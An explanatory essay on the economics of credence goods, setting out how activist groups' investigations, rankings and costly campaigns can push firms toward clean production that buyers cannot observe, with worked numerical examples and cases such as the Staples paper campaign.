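# How activists certify corporate conduct that buyers cannot observe

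## What is a credence good, and why does the market supply too little of it?

A credence attribute is a quality of a product or firm that buyers cannot verify, either before or after they buy. Examples include whether children sewed a shirt, what kind of forest a ream of paper came from, and how carefully an AI developer tests a system before release. A credence good is a product that people value partly for such an attribute. Markets tend to supply too little of these goods because a firm that pays for better conduct has trouble showing that it did. A certifier is anyone else who tells buyers whether a firm has the attribute. It can be a hired auditor, an industry body, or an activist, which here means an outside group that wants less of some corporate harm and tries to influence firms without using the state.

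### Search, experience and credence

Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which a buyer cannot readily judge even after using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, since a shopper can try them on, and wine as an example of an experience good, since a buyer has to taste it. Their examples of credence goods include organic food and tuna caught without harming dolphins, because a buyer cannot taste how the tuna was caught. Most products have qualities of all three kinds (a jacket's fit, how long it lasts, who stitched it),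 so "credence attribute" is usually more exact than "credence good".

Economists also use "credence good" for expert services such as car repair, medicine and financial advice. The seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer does not, so the seller can do too much work, do too little, or bill for work that was never done. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a field experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment.

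Activists who certify companies mostly deal with hidden production conduct. Buyers of dolphin-friendly tuna know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, even after eating the tuna. This affects which remedies are available. In a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that expert sellers served buyers much better when the rules made the sellers liable for insufficient service. Liability can work for car repairs because a car that still will not start is evidence of insufficient service, but a shirt gives its owner no evidence that children sewed it.

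### A gain that nobody collects

Suppose firms can make a product with a damaging technology, which causes harm that buyers dislike but cannot see, or with a clean technology that costs 2 more per unit. Buyers would pay 10 for an ordinary product and 14 for one they knew to be clean. If they could tell the products apart, the extra 4 in value would cover the extra 2 in cost and leave 2 per unit for buyers and firms to share.

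Now suppose buyers can no longer tell which products are clean, and there are many firms, each a price taker, meaning that it must accept the market price. If buyers think a share *q* of the products is clean, they pay every firm 10 + 4*q*. Trusting buyers, who think all the products are clean, pay 14, and buyers who think half are clean pay 12. No single firm's choice changes *q*, so a firm saves 2 by using the damaging technology whatever buyers believe. Every firm therefore uses it. Buyers foresee this, so *q* falls to zero and the price falls to 10.

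Buyers in this market pay 10 for a product worth 10 to them, so nobody is cheated. But the better trade, worth 2 per unit, does not happen. That figure counts only what buyers would have paid for, so any further harm to workers or forests adds to the loss.

Game theorists call the outcome an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing behaviour alone and beliefs match what people actually do. With the price at 10, a firm that goes clean by itself pays 2 more and earns nothing for it, so no firm does, and buyers are correct to believe that everything on the shelf is ordinary. An outcome in which all firms are clean and the price is 14 is not an equilibrium, because any one firm could save 2 by switching to ordinary production.

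The example is a case of moral hazard, in which firms choose cheaper conduct because buyers cannot observe it. In a closely related problem, adverse selection, sellers differ from the start and the better ones leave the market. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) illustrates this with used cars. In the paper's model, quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. Every car should therefore be sold, since buyers value it more than owners do. But at a price *p* of up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2 and are worth an average of 0.75*p* to buyers, so buyers refuse. At a price above 2, all the cars are on offer, but their average quality is 1, so they are worth an average of only 1.5 to buyers. No car is sold at any price. Akerlof therefore counts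 the loss of honest business, as well as the losses of people who were cheated, as a cost of dishonesty.

Hidden conduct can involve both problems. A mill that happens to stand beside a tree farm is clean from the start, but it may leave for another trade if the market pays 10 for everything. A mill that could log either kind of forest has a choice to make. Unexpected news lets buyers tell the good mills from the bad ones, but it cannot change what a mill did last year. News can change a mill's choice only if the mill expects it when choosing.

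### Why the clean firm cannot simply say so

A clean firm can advertise its conduct, but this helps only if it changes what buyers believe. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, evidence makes a buyer more confident that a firm is clean only to the extent that clean firms are more likely than damaging ones to have it. Suppose 100 of 200 firms are clean, and a buyer who cannot tell which ones pays 12. If an outsider gives a seal to all 100 clean firms and, by mistake, to 25 damaging ones, then 100 of the 125 firms with a seal are clean. The buyer's belief that a firm with a seal is clean rises from 50% to 80%, and the price the buyer will pay rises to 13.20. If firms award themselves the seal instead, all 200 do so, only half of the firms with a seal are clean, and the buyer still pays 12.

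Advertising of this sort is cheap talk, a claim that nobody can check and that costs a dishonest firm no more to make than an honest one. For example, Zambujal-Oliveira, Silva and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Game Theory Analysis of Third-Party Regulation in Organic Supply Chains*, note that some producers have an incentive to relabel conventional food as organic and collect the higher price. McCluskey, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Organic Foods*, points out that the dishonest producer also has lower production costs, so a false claim is more profitable than a true one.

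Price does a little better, under special conditions. A firm that can set its own price, unlike a price taker, can sometimes use a high one as a costly signal, an action that buyers believe because it would be unprofitable for a firm making a false claim. Suppose the damaging technology costs 6 per unit and the clean one 8, and charging 14 instead of 10 drives some customers away. A damaging firm earns 4 per customer at the low price and 8 at the high one, so it will not charge 14 if more than half its customers would leave. A clean firm earns 2 at the low price and 6 at the high one, so it can lose up to two thirds of its customers without being worse off. If the share who leave is between half and two thirds, only clean firms charge 14, and buyers can infer the technology from the price. *Strategic Activism in an Uncertain World* (van der Made, 2019) describes a 2013 model by Heijnen in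 which a monopolist whose technology is already fixed can reveal it by its price. In the example above, though, a clean firm must lose more than half its customers to reveal its technology, so the signal is a poor way to increase sales of clean products.

The remaining possibility is reputation. Sheldon (2016), in *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*, traces a long literature on how high-quality experience goods survive in the market through reputation, price signals, repeat purchase and the presence of some informed buyers. These mechanisms require someone on the buying side to find out about quality. In Akerlof's account, a brand name protects buyers by giving them "a means of retaliation" because they can stop buying a product that disappoints them. Buyers cannot retaliate against conduct they never discover. McCluskey concludes that high-quality credence goods need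 both repeat purchase and third-party monitoring, so that monitoring can expose a firm's misconduct and customers can punish it by not buying again.

### Who else could tell buyers

Guarantees, another of Akerlof's remedies, have the same problem as brands, because a product doesn't break when a claim about how it was made is false. The state can demand records, set standards and fine liars, as it does for food labels. But van der Made, citing Darby and Karni, points out that the limits on private remedies can also hamper public ones. A government inspector was not in the forest to see what happened either, and much of the conduct that buyers care about happens in other countries. A hired certifier can enter a factory because the firm lets it in, but the firm also pays it, which is a reason to doubt its findings. An activist takes no fee but wants people to buy less of the damaging product,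 which is another reason for doubt.

None of them can look at everything, so chance plays a part. Suppose a railway lets passengers board on trust. The fare is 2, the fine for dodging it is 20, and checking one passenger costs the company 1. If inspectors never came, nobody would buy a ticket, but if everybody bought one, the company would stop sending inspectors. The stable outcome is a pair of mixed strategies, in which each side chooses between actions at random with set probabilities, so that the other cannot predict the choice. Inspectors check one passenger in ten, so dodging costs 2 on average, the same as the fare. One passenger in twenty dodges, so a check brings in 1 on average, the same as its cost. Each side's probability depends on the other side's stakes, and some dodging always remains. *Saints and Markets* (Feddersen and Gilligan, 2001) finds equilibria of this type for an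 activist who may investigate one of two firms.

### The Staples campaign

Van der Made's example of activists supplying such information is the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, disclosing that the American office-supply chain Staples used trees from old-growth rainforests for its paper. According to records from the time, other groups played the leading part. A campaign press release, LA Indymedia's *Activists Convince Staples to go Old-Growth Free* (2002), lists the network as one of 25 named groups in a coalition, and the announcement by Staples (2002) names only two forest groups, ForestEthics and the Dogwood Alliance, among those it worked with. The organisers' account in American Whitewater's *Dogwood Alliance Scores Protection for Southern Forests* (2002) says these two led a two-year campaign with more than 600 protests at Staples stores, advertisements featuring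 the band R.E.M., and tens of thousands of letters and calls to the chief executive. The campaign did much more than supply information, so the case cannot show what effect the information would have had without the protests.

In November 2002 Staples promised to raise the recycled content of its paper products to an average of 30% and to phase out paper from endangered forests. Pereira and Chipello (2002), in *Staples' Recycled-Content Goal For Paper Items Triples to 30%*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the average was then under 10%, that Staples had set no timetable, and that it had yet to define "endangered". They also reported that a ream of Staples' own copy paper with 30% recycled content sold for $2.75, the same as a ream made from virgin fibre, although a Staples executive said that recycled paper was generally slightly more expensive. On that product, at least, Staples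 charged no premium of the 14-against-10 kind. If the policy was profitable, it was probably because it kept customers and stopped the protests.

Three years later, Trillium Asset Management's *Nailing Down Staples' Forest Commitments* reported that recycled content had risen from about 9% to 28.5%, but that Staples was lagging on its endangered-forest pledge. Trillium was an investor that had itself pressed Staples for the promises, and it relied on conversations with the company and the campaigners, so its praise is less credible than its criticism. Staples could calculate its recycled content, but to know which forests its paper came from, it would have had to trace every supplier's wood. ForestEthics told Trillium that the company still needed a system for doing so. The origin of the paper was therefore a credence attribute for Staples as well as for its customers.

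The activists kept watching and published grades. Dogwood Alliance's *Office Supply Industry Leaders Shift Toward Environmental Responsibility* (2007) gave Staples a B, among the best marks of five companies. It criticised all five for buying from Asia Pulp & Paper, a large producer that it accused of destroying endangered forests in Indonesia. Five months later Staples dropped the supplier, which had provided about 9% of its own-brand paper, and called it a "great peril to our brand" (Butler, 2008, *Staples dumps Asia Pulp & Paper over its destruction of virgin rainforests*). Seven years after the original promise, Dogwood Alliance's *Green Grades 09* (2009) gave Staples an A- for responsible forestry and a C- for plantations and controversial sources.

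## How can an activist's report make firms invest in what buyers cannot see?

The Staples campaign combined information with protests, but Feddersen and Gilligan's model isolates the effect of information. In it, the activist can only investigate one firm and tell buyers about it, without pickets or allies in government. Under some conditions, the prospect of a report is enough to make firms pay for a technology their customers will never see.

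### The players and their moves

The model has two firms whose products are imperfect substitutes. Most buyers could use either product but many prefer one of them, as with two brands of copy paper. Each firm chooses between a damaging technology and a clean one that costs more. The model treats both firms as price takers, although two firms would usually have some control over their prices. This simplification matters a good deal to the results.

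Volle and González (2019), in *Incidence of the Naming and Shaming Strategies of an NGO*, model all buyers as a single representative consumer. Their activist wants to minimise the total social cost of trade, such as the pollution from everything the two firms sell.

Two firms first choose their technologies, which buyers cannot see. The activist may then investigate one of the firms and send buyers a message calling it clean or damaging. Buyers decide what to buy from each firm, and they learn nothing more about how the products were made from using them. In van der Made's account of the model, the investigation costs the activist nothing, the message reaches every buyer, and everyone knows what the clean technology costs and how much the activist cares. Nothing forces the activist to tell the truth. Mahenc (2015) points out in *Honest versus Misleading Certification* that the activist may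 even call a clean product damaging to reduce total sales, which raises the question of why buyers would believe the message.

A firm's profit is its margin per unit times the number of units it sells. The clean technology lowers the margin, so it raises profit only if it attracts enough customers or keeps enough from leaving. Without the activist, a firm's technology has no effect on its sales, so both firms choose the damaging one. With the activist, a firm's technology may affect its sales, so the firm considers how likely this is and how many customers it could gain or lose.

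### An example with 100 buyers

The following example uses invented numbers, not Feddersen and Gilligan's, and a simpler activist that always tells the truth. One hundred buyers each buy one unit from firm A or firm B at a fixed price of 10. Buyers still value an ordinary product at 10 and one that is certain to be clean at 14. A unit costs 4 to make with the damaging technology and 6 with the clean one, so a firm earns 6 per customer if it is damaging and 4 if it is clean. When buyers see no difference between the firms, each firm has 50 customers and earns 300 if it is damaging or 200 if it is clean. The activist tosses a coin to decide which firm to investigate. If its report leads buyers to think that one firm is clean and the other damaging, *k* of the damaging firm's 50 customers move to the clean firm.

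Suppose buyers believe that both firms are clean. If they are right, the report only confirms their belief, and A earns 200. If A secretly uses the damaging technology, the activist investigates B half the time. Buyers then notice nothing, and A earns 300. Otherwise the activist exposes A, which loses *k* customers and earns 6 × (50 − *k*), or 300 − 6*k*. Cheating therefore earns 300 − 3*k* on average. A does at least as well by staying clean when 200 ≥ 300 − 3*k*, so *k* must be at least 34.

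Suppose instead that buyers believe both firms are damaging. A firm that stays damaging earns 300. If A alone turns clean, half the time the activist investigates B. Buyers then still think A is damaging, and A earns 200. The other half of the time, the activist reports that A is clean, and A gains *k* customers and earns 4 × (50 + *k*), or 200 + 4*k*. A's average earnings are 200 + 2*k*. Turning clean pays only if 200 + 2*k* ≥ 300, so *k* must be at least 50, which is all of B's customers.

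With *k* between 34 and 49, the same buyers, costs and activist can produce two equilibria, in which firms are either all clean or all damaging, as buyers expect. Either way, the clean technology costs a firm 100 in profit on its own 50 customers. A firm that cheats risks losing customers worth 6 each, while a lone clean firm hopes to win customers worth only 4 each, because it pays more to serve them. The same number of customers switching therefore gives a firm a stronger reason to stay clean than to become clean.

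The activist is weak in the bad outcome largely because it can investigate only one firm. If it could investigate both, it would always expose a cheat and always recognize a lone clean firm. Staying clean would then be worthwhile if *k* were at least 17. Turning clean alone would be worthwhile if *k* were at least 25, so the bad outcome would no longer be an equilibrium when *k* is above 25.

### Exposing bad firms and praising good ones

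The activist in the example publishes whatever it finds, but many real groups specialise in reporting either good or bad conduct. Fleckinger, Glachant and Moineville (2017) show in *Incentives for Quality in Friendly and Hostile Informational Environments* that this changes what firms do. They call a market friendly if good quality is more likely than bad to come to light, and hostile if the reverse is true. A friendly market always has exactly one equilibrium, while a hostile market can have several.

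The 100-buyer example shows the same pattern. Suppose the activist publishes only bad findings. If buyers believe both firms are clean, a firm that cheats has a one-in-two chance of losing *k* customers, so the clean outcome is still an equilibrium when *k* is at least 34. If buyers believe both firms are damaging, a firm that turns clean gains nothing, because the activist stays silent when it finds nothing bad, and even buyers who notice the silence cannot tell which firm it investigated. The bad outcome is therefore an equilibrium however readily customers switch firms.

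If the activist instead publishes only good findings, a firm can cheat without risk when buyers think firms are clean, because the activist will not expose it. The clean outcome therefore collapses, and the bad outcome is the only one left for any *k* below 50.

Exposure thus leads firms to invest when buyers expect good conduct, and praise does so when they expect bad conduct. Fleckinger and colleagues similarly conclude that the kind of disclosure that contradicts buyers' expectations raises quality most.

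Later work partly supports this. Volle and González (2023), in *Championing and Shaming in a Credence Good Market*, model a single firm that can also signal its quality through its price. In their model, when the price does not reveal quality, buyers and high-quality producers prefer an inquiry that certifies good firms if such firms are rare. In 2019, however, the same two economists had expected a campaign group to choose shaming in industries where few firms were trying to produce cleanly. The models are similar, so the best choice for an activist seems to depend on details that campaigners could not easily check.

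### Why close substitutes help

The number of customers who move, *k*, depends on how similar the two products are. Suppose each buyer would pay something extra to stay with a favourite firm, and that this amount is spread evenly between zero and some maximum across each firm's 50 customers. A clean product is worth 4 more than a damaging one, so a customer leaves an exposed firm if the extra amount is less than 4.

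If the most any customer would pay to stay is 8, half of the 50 customers would pay less than 4, so 25 leave, which is too few to keep either firm clean. If the maximum is 5, 40 leave, and the clean outcome is an equilibrium. At 4 or less, all 50 leave. The clean outcome requires a maximum no higher than a little under 6.

A report does more damage to a firm that cheats when its product has closer substitutes, even if buyers care no more about the harm. A stationer's customer can buy similar paper elsewhere, but a customer who has built a business around one supplier's product may stay despite disliking the supplier's conduct just as much.

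In Van der Made's account of Feddersen and Gilligan's model, if the firms' products are close enough substitutes, there are mixed-strategy equilibria in which both firms are likely to choose the clean technology. Buyers then know how likely each firm is to have chosen it but not whether it did, so an activist's report gives them new information.

The example shows how firms can be willing to choose at random. Take *k* = 40, and suppose each firm is clean with a probability of one half. Buyers then value a product with no report at 12, halfway between 10 and 14. A report that A is clean makes A's product worth 2 more to buyers than B's. This gap moves half as many customers as a gap of 4, so A has 70 customers and B has 30. A report that A is damaging has the opposite effect. When the activist investigates its rival, a firm therefore has 30 or 70 customers with equal probability, or 50 on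 average.

A clean firm therefore averages 60 customers and earns 4 × 60 = 240. A damaging firm averages 40 customers and earns 6 × 40 = 240. Both technologies earn the same, so a firm has no reason to prefer either.

More generally, if each firm is clean with probability *q*, a clean firm earns 200 + 2*k*(1 − *q*) and a damaging one earns 300 − 3*kq*. They earn the same amount when *q* = 100/*k* − 2.

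| Customers who would leave an exposed firm (*k*) | Is it an equilibrium for both firms to be clean? | Is it an equilibrium for both firms to be damaging? | Chance of clean production at which both technologies pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | Yes | None |
| 35 | Yes | Yes | 86% |
| 40 | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| 45 | Yes | Yes | 22% |
| 50 | Yes | Only just | 0% |

The last column gives the tipping point. With *k* = 40, if everyone expects a 60% chance that a firm is clean, a clean firm earns 232 and a damaging one 228, so firms have a reason to become cleaner. If everyone expects a 40% chance, a clean firm earns 248 and a damaging one 252, so firms have a reason to become dirtier. The tipping point is lower when substitutes are closer, so buyers need less initial confidence that firms are clean.

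In Feddersen and Gilligan's model, the random choice makes clean production likely when the products are close substitutes, whereas in the example the balancing probability falls as *k* rises. This is probably because the example's activist always investigates and always tells the truth, while theirs chooses whom to investigate and what to say, so buyers have reason to discount its reports. Anything that weakens the reports raises the balancing probability. If the example's activist investigated a firm only 85% of the time, for instance, the balancing probability of clean production at *k* = 40 would be about 95% instead of 50%.

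Random choice also means that buyers can punish one damaging firm by switching to another damaging firm. Mahenc and Volle (2021), in *Price Signaling and Quality Monitoring in Markets for Credence Goods*, describe how a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, led the American environmental regulator to accuse Volkswagen in September 2015 of cheating in emissions tests. Volkswagen's worldwide sales slipped in October, according to Volle and González. But later tests by the German car club ADAC found that diesel models from Volvo, Renault and Jeep emitted more than ten times the European limit for nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Switching from a Volkswagen to one of those cars would have done little to reduce air pollution.

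### When only one firm is clean

Feddersen and Gilligan also find equilibria in which one firm is clean and the other is damaging, although buyers never observe the difference. This seems odd at first, since the damaging firm should be able to pass as clean.

In the example, an activist can keep one firm clean by always investigating it. Suppose that *k* is 30, which is too low for a coin-tossing activist to keep both firms clean, and that the activist always investigates A. Buyers believe that A is clean and B is damaging, so A has 80 customers and B has 20. A earns 4 × 80 = 320. If A switched to the damaging technology, the activist would report it, buyers would think both firms were damaging, and A would earn only 6 × 50 = 300, so A stays clean. B earns 6 × 20 = 120. If B turned clean, nobody would report it, so it would keep the same 20 customers and earn only 4 × 20 = 80. B therefore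 stays damaging.

Buyers are right about both firms, though no one has inspected B's factory. They can infer that B is damaging because it would gain nothing from being clean. In the real world, they could be wrong about a particular firm if its managers cared about more than profit.

Concentrating on one firm helps because the activist can make only one investigation. If a coin toss decides which firm to investigate, each firm has only a one-in-two chance of being investigated. A firm that is certain to be investigated will stay clean if just 25 customers would move. But the activist gives up on the other firm, which in this example still sells 20 damaging units. The activist must also investigate reliably, because with *k* at 30, A would start cheating if the activist investigated it less than eight times in nine.

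Real campaigns often concentrate on one large company. Krautheim and Verdier (2012), in *Globalization, Credence Goods and International Civil Society*, give the example of Nike, which in the 1990s faced widespread criticism over conditions in its suppliers' factories, followed by weak demand. In May 1998 its chief executive, Phil Knight, said he believed that American consumers did not want products made under abusive conditions. The company then raised the minimum age for workers and applied American clean-air rules in all its factories. Krautheim and Verdier cite a 2011 study by Harrison and Scorse, which found that the campaigns caused such changes. The case resembles the model in that one firm improved under scrutiny, but press coverage and public shame also helped the campaigners.

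Van der Made, whose model has only one firm, conjectures that with several firms only some would adopt the clean technology. He reasons that the difference between clean and damaging products can benefit both kinds of firm, because they no longer compete for the same customers. In the 100-buyer example, however, B's earnings fall from 300 to 120 because it cannot lower its price to keep the customers who care least.

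### Who gains

Feddersen and Gilligan conclude that the activist can raise the social welfare from market exchange. In the example, when both firms switch from damaging to clean conduct, each of the 100 buyers gets a product worth 4 more for the same price, a total gain of 400. Each firm earns 200 instead of 300, so together they lose 200. The net gain is 200, or 2 per unit, which buyers and firms could not obtain while conduct stayed hidden.

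If only A turns clean, with *k* at 30, the total gain is smaller. After production costs, the 80 clean units create 8 of value each and the 20 damaging ones create 6 each. The total is 760, which is 160 more than when both firms are damaging. But 30 buyers have given up a favourite worth 2 more to them on average, a loss of 60, so the net gain is 100.

Both firms would rather the activist did not exist, and they would not choose for both to be clean even if they could credibly promise it. Each stays clean only for fear of losing customers to the other. These results depend on the fixed price. If buyers who trusted the product paid 13 for it, each firm would earn 7 × 50 = 350, more than the 300 it earned when both were damaging, and each buyer would still be better off by 1.

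Krautheim and Verdier study a case in which a firm can gain from activists' scrutiny. A firm in a rich country can move production to a poorer one where costs are lower and regulators are weak. Its customers expect that it will be tempted to use a dirty technology there, so they buy less. Both the firm and its customers might be better off if it could commit to clean production, but a promise alone would not convince customers. If a campaign group might expose dirty production, the firm has more reason to produce cleanly and customers are more willing to buy. The firm can then move abroad in cases where it would otherwise have stayed at home.

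But buyers can also lose from this arrangement. They fund the group through donations, and they get none of the savings from dirty production, because a firm that wants to pass as clean has to charge a clean firm's price. Krautheim and Verdier find that, for some levels of transport cost, buyers would be better off without such groups.

More information does not always reduce harm, either. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) includes an example in which better information about how much goods harm the environment can raise or lower total harm, depending on the range of harm levels. Total harm could rise if good news makes people buy more. A shopper who feared that a product was terrible and learns that it is only fairly bad may buy it for the first time. The 100-buyer example rules this out because every buyer buys exactly one unit. Feddersen and Gilligan's activist cares about total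 harm, so it has to consider the possible increase in purchases.

### Where the activist's power comes from

Van der Made argues that Feddersen and Gilligan's activist has considerable power because, in their model, the activist bears no costs and firms cannot set prices. Because the activist bears no costs, its message reaches everyone. The example shows how much the result depends on each of these assumptions.

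If investigating is free, the activist loses nothing by continuing to do it, even when both firms are certain to be clean and there is nothing to find. The threat therefore survives, although the activist never needs to carry it out. If investigations cost even a little, some cheating would have to remain, as with the railway's ticket inspectors.

An activist that chooses which firms to monitor can also choose the wrong ones. Deka, Yiannaka and Giannakas (2024), in *The economic impacts of social activism and corporate social responsibility*, model a firm that might misrepresent the quality of its food and an activist that decides whether to monitor it. The more the firm spends on visible good works, the less likely the activist is to monitor it, and the more likely the firm is to misrepresent its product. The activist would do better if it could ignore the good works and choose its targets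 at random.

The report also has to reach enough buyers. With *k* at 40, an activist that reaches everyone can keep both firms clean. If only half the buyers heard the report, 20 customers would leave an exposed firm instead of 40. Cheating would then earn 240 on average against 200 for staying clean, so both firms would cheat. To prevent this, at least 34 of the 40 customers who would leave have to hear the report. A group whose findings reach only a few committed readers is therefore in a much weaker position than the model's activist, even if the group is always right and its readers always act on what they learn. If the activist can pay to reach more people, it also has to decide how large a campaign is worth its cost.

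Fixed prices deny an exposed firm its best defence, which is to cut its price. With *k* at 40, an exposed firm keeps only 10 customers at a price of 10 and earns 60. If it could cut its price to 7.50 while its rival stayed at 10, it would keep 35 customers and earn 122.50. Cheating would then earn an average of 211.25, more than the 200 from staying clean, so the clean outcome would no longer be an equilibrium. In van der Made's model, where the firm sets its own price, it does cut that price when enough buyers learn of its misconduct.

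Fixed prices also prevent a clean firm from using a high price to signal its quality, which Volle and González list among the weaknesses of Feddersen and Gilligan's model. The assumption is fair for some markets. Mahenc and Volle describe the French wine trade of the early 1900s, in which some merchants sold *piquette*, a drink made from diluted grape residue, as wine. Growers were price takers, so an honest grower could not prove the quality of his wine by charging more. Fake wine had only about 5% of the market, but together with imports and large harvests it helped push the price of a hectolitre in the south of France down to 6 francs in 1904–6, from an average of 16 in the 1890s.

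After mass protests, a law of June 1907 and later decrees defined what could be sold as wine, and a growers' confederation began monitoring compliance. Mahenc and Volle credit this monitoring with ending the fraud. But the state created a fraud-repression service the same year, so the growers' monitors had the backing of legal penalties, which Feddersen and Gilligan's activist lacks.

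## Why would buyers believe an activist who wants them to buy less?

The 100-buyer example assumed an activist that always tells the truth. But a group that cares only about harm, and whose members never buy the product, gains whenever buyers think worse of the product, even if it is clean.

An environmental group "is not automatically a supplier of reliable information", according to *PhD research* (2007), the University of Groningen's announcement of the economist Pim Heijnen's thesis. Heijnen separates abuses that buyers already know about, such as the killing of animals for fur, from abuses that are news to them. A group campaigning against fur only has to stress the cruelty, but one reporting an unknown abuse also has to convince people that it is not twisting the facts.

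### What free words can convey

How much can a free message from an interested party tell anyone? The standard answer comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They prove that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that messages can tell the receiver more when the two sides' aims are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired them. The theorem stands.)

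Suppose a product's harm is somewhere between 0 and 60, with every value equally likely. Buyers want to cut their purchases by an amount equal to the harm, and the activist wants a cut 3 points bigger. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual cut and the one it wants. If buyers believed exact figures, the activist would add 3 to all of them. Buyers would learn to subtract 3, the activist would add more, and buyers would soon learn nothing from the figures.

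Buyers can still believe three vaguer statements, that the harm is "below 8", "between 8 and 28" or "above 28". They cut their purchases by the middle of the stated range, which is 4, 18 or 44. If the harm is exactly 28, the activist would like a cut of 31, which is halfway between 18 and 44, so either of the top two statements suits it equally well. If the harm is 20, it would like a cut of 23. The honest statement leads to a cut of 18, which is closer to 23 than the 44 it would get by exaggerating, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

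No equilibrium in this example has four informative statements. If the activist wanted a cut at least 15 points bigger than the one buyers want, buyers would learn nothing from its statements. However small the disagreement, there is also an equilibrium in which buyers ignore everything the activist says.

An activist that wants everyone to stop buying, whatever the harm, is much more than 3 points away from buyers. The lecture slides *Comparative Cheap Talk* explain that talk alone is not credible when the sender always wants the same action, as this activist does. One of their examples is a professor who writes that every student will win a Nobel Prize.

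An activist who wants buyers to think badly of every firm can still be credible when it says which firm is worse. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, proves that an expert whose preferences do not depend on the truth can always make some credible comparative statement. Suppose two firms' harms are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60, and the activist wants buyers' combined estimate to be as high as possible. If it says that firm A is worse than firm B, buyers estimate A's harm at 40 and B's at 20. If it says the opposite, they estimate 20 and 40. The total is 60 either way, so the activist gains nothing by ranking the firms wrongly.

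This gives a biased group a reason to publish rankings, as Dogwood Alliance did with its grades for office-supply companies. But buyers cannot learn from a credible ranking whether the best firm on the list is any good. The simple ranking also fails if the activist would much rather damage one firm than the other, and the comparison then has to allow for that known preference.

### What fixed prices do for credibility

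In Feddersen and Gilligan's model, the activist investigates and reports at no cost, so its reports are cheap talk too. They are believable partly because the firms are price takers. Buyers and activists both prefer less damage, but buyers also want a low price, which activists don't care about. When no firm can change its price, that source of disagreement disappears.

In the 100-buyer example, everyone buys exactly one unit, so the activist can influence only where they buy it. As before, 40 customers would leave an exposed firm and each firm is clean half the time, so a good report on A gives it 70 customers and a bad one gives it 30. If A is clean and the activist says so, an average of 15 people buy a damaging product, since B is damaging half the time. If it lies, the average is 35. If A is damaging, the average is 65 with the truth and 85 with a lie. The truth leads to fewer damaging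 purchases either way, so the activist tells it out of self-interest and buyers can safely believe it.

This no longer holds when buyers can stop buying altogether. Suppose a clean unit does half the harm of a damaging one, and the activist calls A damaging when it is clean. If 14 or more of the 100 buyers respond by giving up the product, the lie reduces total harm. Buyers who understand this will stop trusting bad news from the activist.

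In *Watching the Watchers* (2019) and again in a 2021 paper, Mahenc and Volle read Feddersen and Gilligan's model as one in which a certifier biased towards the environment sends consumers misleading messages. This reading is compatible with the welfare gain that Feddersen and Gilligan find, because in equilibrium buyers know the activist's motives and discount its messages correctly, so on average they are not fooled. The bias still does harm, because firms have less reason to be clean when buyers discount the activist's reports. Mahenc and Volle avoid this problem in their own models by assuming that the auditor is honest but sometimes wrong.

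### Spending that persuades

Heijnen's solution is to make the activist pay. The model appeared in a 2007 working paper, *Informative advertising by an environmental group*, and in revised form in a 2013 journal article, which this account follows.

One firm sells one product, which does either low or high damage per unit. The firm and the activist know which, but buyers know only the odds. The low-damage version, called "clean" here, still does some harm. Both versions cost the firm the same per unit, as could happen with an engine whose fuel-saving design is expensive to develop but not to build. The firm therefore charges the same price for either, so buyers can't infer the damage from the price.

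Each person values the product at *V*, can buy it at price *p*, and would feel guilt from buying it equal to the damage they expect per unit multiplied by a personal weight between 0 and 1. The weights are spread evenly, so the share of people who buy is (*V* − *p*) divided by the expected damage. Suppose *V* is 11, *p* is 10, and the damage per unit is *dL* = 2 for the clean product and *dH* = 4 for the damaging one. Then half of the people buy if they believe the product is clean, and a quarter buy if they believe it is damaging.

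The activist minimises the sum of its own spending and the harm from all sales. It counts a harm of *gL* = 2 for each clean unit and *gH* = 8 for each damaging one, so it minds damaging production more than buyers do. The harm figures in the table are these values multiplied by the share of people who buy.

| The product really is | Harm if buyers think it clean | Harm if buyers think it damaging | Most the activist would pay to make buyers think it damaging |
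|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damaging | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The activist always wants buyers to think the product is damaging, but it would spend up to four times as much to convince them when that is true. Suppose buyers believe an accusation only if the campaign behind it visibly cost 1. If the product is clean, the activist would spend 1 to prevent 0.5 of harm, so it stays quiet. If the product is damaging, spending 1 prevents 2 of harm, so it runs the campaign. Buyers are right to believe this costly signal, however it is worded, because only a truthful activist would send it.

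The same reasoning gives the general range. Let *x* be the spending that convinces buyers. Convincing them lowers sales from (*V* − *p*)/*dL* to (*V* − *p*)/*dH*, and each lost sale is worth *gL* or *gH* to the activist. A false accusation does not pay if *x* is at least

(*V* − *p*)(1/*dL* − 1/*dH*)*gL*,

and a true one pays if *x* is at most

(*V* − *p*)(1/*dL* − 1/*dH*)*gH*.

In the example, the limits are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 0.25 × 8 = 2. Any amount between them can work, but spending more than 0.5 is wasteful, so Heijnen uses the lower limit when comparing results.

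The signal works only if buyers can judge how much money, effort or risk went into a campaign, as they roughly can with a prime-time television advertisement. Heijnen's other example is Greenpeace illegally attaching labels to Disney-branded pyjamas to warn shoppers of toxic ingredients. No one had checked the labels, but shoppers could see that the action took effort and risk. On this reasoning, the 600 protests against Staples gave buyers evidence as well as putting pressure on the company, since few people would keep protesting for two years over a charge they did not believe.

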